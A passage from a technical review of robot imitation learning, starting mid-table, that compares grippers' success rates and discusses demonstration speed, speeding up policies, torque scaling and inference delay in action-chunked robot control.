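| Task and training data | Robotiq gripper | Fin Ray gripper | Allegro hand | Ability hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, robot only | 40% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place, human data added | 40% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
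| Pick and place, ImMimic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push, robot only | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Push, human data added | 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Push, ImMimic | 40% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Hammer, robot only | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer, human data added | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Flip, robot only | 60% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Flip, human data added | 60% | 80% | 0% | 90% |

On the flipping task, ImMimic reached 100% success with both the Robotiq gripper and the Ability hand. ImMimic did not help where the hardware was unsuitable. The Ability hand grasped the hammer poorly because of its short thumb, and never succeeded with it. The large Allegro hand couldn't hold the spatula firmly and succeeded at most 20% of the time. Each rate comes from ten attempts, so a single attempt changes it by ten percentage points.

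The improvement depended on pairing the right moments. When Liu and colleagues mixed human samples with random robot samples instead, success with both the Robotiq gripper and the Ability hand was the same as with robot data alone for picking and placing, and lower for flipping. Pairing by movement worked better than pairing by appearance. They didn't test the method without resampling, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from matching the durations.

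On average, the paths recorded with the two grippers were closer to the human paths than those recorded with the two robot hands, so a hand with more human-like fingers did not necessarily move more like a person. Liu and colleagues suggest that how the hand is mounted and how the arm moves also matter.

### What happens when demonstrations are too fast

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) directly measured the effect of a speed difference between robot and expert in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*. Their simulated robot learned by trial and error, and its reward depended on how closely its video matched an expert's. To account for the order of events, the method compared each step only with nearby steps in the expert's video, which assumes that the robot and the expert move at about the same speed.

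In one experiment, the expert's video was sped up by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame. When the task was to lift a basketball to a hoop, the success rate was 94% at normal speed, 92% at double speed, 77% at triple speed and 44% at quadruple speed. Results at quadruple speed varied widely between training runs.

Fu and colleagues think the faster videos were missing important frames, such as the moment of a grasp. The comparison window probably contributed too. At quadruple speed, the expert reaches by frame 25 the point that a normal-speed robot reaches at step 100, but the method compares step 100 only with frames 90 to 110. A policy trained by cloning has no such window, so the exact success rates don't carry over to it, though the loss of important frames could affect either method.

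### Running a policy faster than its demonstrations

People who teleoperate robots move slowly to avoid mistakes, and a policy trained on their demonstrations copies their pace. A factory or household would usually prefer a robot that works faster than its demonstrator. The *ALOHA* operators in *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) moved slowly for this reason. Tiny variations between successive joint readings also made the trained policy unstable, so the researchers reduced the data from 50 to 25 steps a second.

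Sending the same commands more quickly changes the physics. The torque that an arm's joints need, leaving out friction and contact, is

τ = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q)

Here q is the position of the joints, q̇ their velocity and q̈ their acceleration. The first term comes from accelerating the arm's mass, the second from forces that arise when several joints move at once, and the third from gravity. If the arm follows the same path s times as fast, its velocity is multiplied by s and its acceleration by s². The first two terms are therefore multiplied by s², while the gravity term stays the same. At three times the speed, the first two terms require nine times the torque from the motors.

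The arm also falls further behind its commands. With a lag of 100 milliseconds, an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second trails by 2 centimetres, and at three times the speed it trails by 6. According to *SAIL* (2025), this leads to further errors because the camera shows the arm in positions that the demonstrations don't contain, and the policy then chooses worse actions. Even a policy that copied the slow demonstrations perfectly would have this problem when run faster.

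When a robot performs a task faster or slower than the demonstrator did, the free motion of objects doesn't change pace to match. A ball thrown at half the demonstrated speed travels about a quarter as far, so Chi and colleagues ran the tossing task at full speed. A faster robot may likewise arrive before a swinging object has settled.

*AdaTempo* (2026) divides methods for speeding up a policy into those that act while the robot is running and those that change the demonstrations beforehand. SAIL is mostly the first kind. It adjusts the speed and accounts for the controller's errors when it generates actions, so that successive predictions remain consistent. In seven tasks on two physical robots, it ran up to 3.2 times as fast as the demonstrations.

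*DemoSpeedup* (2025) describes the second approach. The researchers first train a policy on the normal demonstrations and measure its entropy at every frame, which is low when the policy is nearly certain of the next action. They found that low entropy often marks moments that need precision, as when every demonstrator inserts a part in the same way. They then shorten the recordings by removing a larger share of the high-entropy frames, and train a new policy on the result. The new policies were up to three times as fast with similar success rates, and some succeeded more often than the originals.

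They attribute the higher success to the smaller number of decisions. This is plausible because the bound for policy-induced shift is quadratic in the number of steps. If the error per step stayed the same, a task with a third as many steps would have a bound one-ninth as large. But each step would also cover more distance and may be harder to predict.

*DemoSpeedup* may have done well at speeds where Fu and colleagues' robot did worse because it chose which parts to speed up, although the two learning methods are very different. The robot's controller must also be able to carry out the larger steps.

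Later methods choose which parts to speed up in other ways. *VOLT* (2026) uses images and language to label each segment as safe to speed up or as needing the original speed, such as a grasp or an insertion. *AdaTempo* looks for changes of pace that the demonstrations share. If every operator slows down at the same point, there is probably a reason, whereas one person's pause may be hesitation. In *AutoSpeed* (2026), the policy learns from several versions of each movement at different speeds, and training selects the one that best balances accuracy with how far ahead it reaches.

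### Pauses and seams between action chunks

Large robot policies have the same difficulty as large game-playing models, except that nobody can pause the world. They usually predict an action chunk, carry out part of it and then predict another. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) defines the inference delay as

d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

where δ is the time needed to produce a chunk, Δt is the length of one control step, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the robot receives a command every 20 milliseconds and the network needs 130, then d = 6.

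In synchronous execution, the robot stops while the network computes the next chunk. If it carries out 25 actions from each chunk, it moves for 500 milliseconds and then stands still for 130, so it spends about a fifth of its time waiting. The demonstrations contain no such stops. The robot brakes and accelerates where the person moved smoothly, which changes its dynamics and gives the policy unfamiliar observations.

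Asynchronous execution avoids the stops by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, as RTC-2B did in browser games. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes a system that runs the policy this way on a separate server, so a robot with a weak computer can use a large network.

But the new chunk starts from an observation that is 130 milliseconds old. As *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explains, the robot carries out d actions from the previous chunk before it can use the new one. If the old chunk was steering left around an obstacle and the new one goes right, the arm jerks from one path to the other. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes the same misalignment and notes that it grows as networks become larger or move to remote computers.

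Discarding the first d actions, as UMI does, corrects the timing but doesn't make the new chunk consistent with the previous one. Real-time chunking, the method in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, treats the actions the robot will carry out during the delay as fixed. The policy generates a chunk by gradually turning random noise into actions, and the method guides this process so that the new actions continue smoothly from the fixed ones, for example by keeping an arm moving left if the fixed actions move it left.

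*VLASH* (2025) takes a different approach and gives the policy the robot's predicted future position. If the robot is at s₁ and will carry out movements a₁ and a₂ before the new chunk starts, the policy receives s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂ instead of s₁. The *Melee* agents' forward prediction worked similarly, but a robot's position is easier to predict than the state of a fighting game because the commanded movements can be added up. The camera image is still old, so the calculation doesn't account for objects that have moved. It also assumes that the arm goes where the commands send it, which is less accurate at high speed or during contact.

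A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly. *FASTER* (2026) criticises earlier work on real-time robot policies for concentrating on smoothness and neglecting reaction time. In the example above, the asynchronous robot takes a new observation every 500 milliseconds. As with AlphaStar, the average reaction time is half that interval plus the delay, or 250 + 130 = 380 milliseconds. The synchronous robot observes every 630 milliseconds, so its average reaction time is 445 milliseconds. Carrying out only ten actions per chunk would cut the asynchronous robot's average to 230 milliseconds but would also create more than twice as many seams between chunks.
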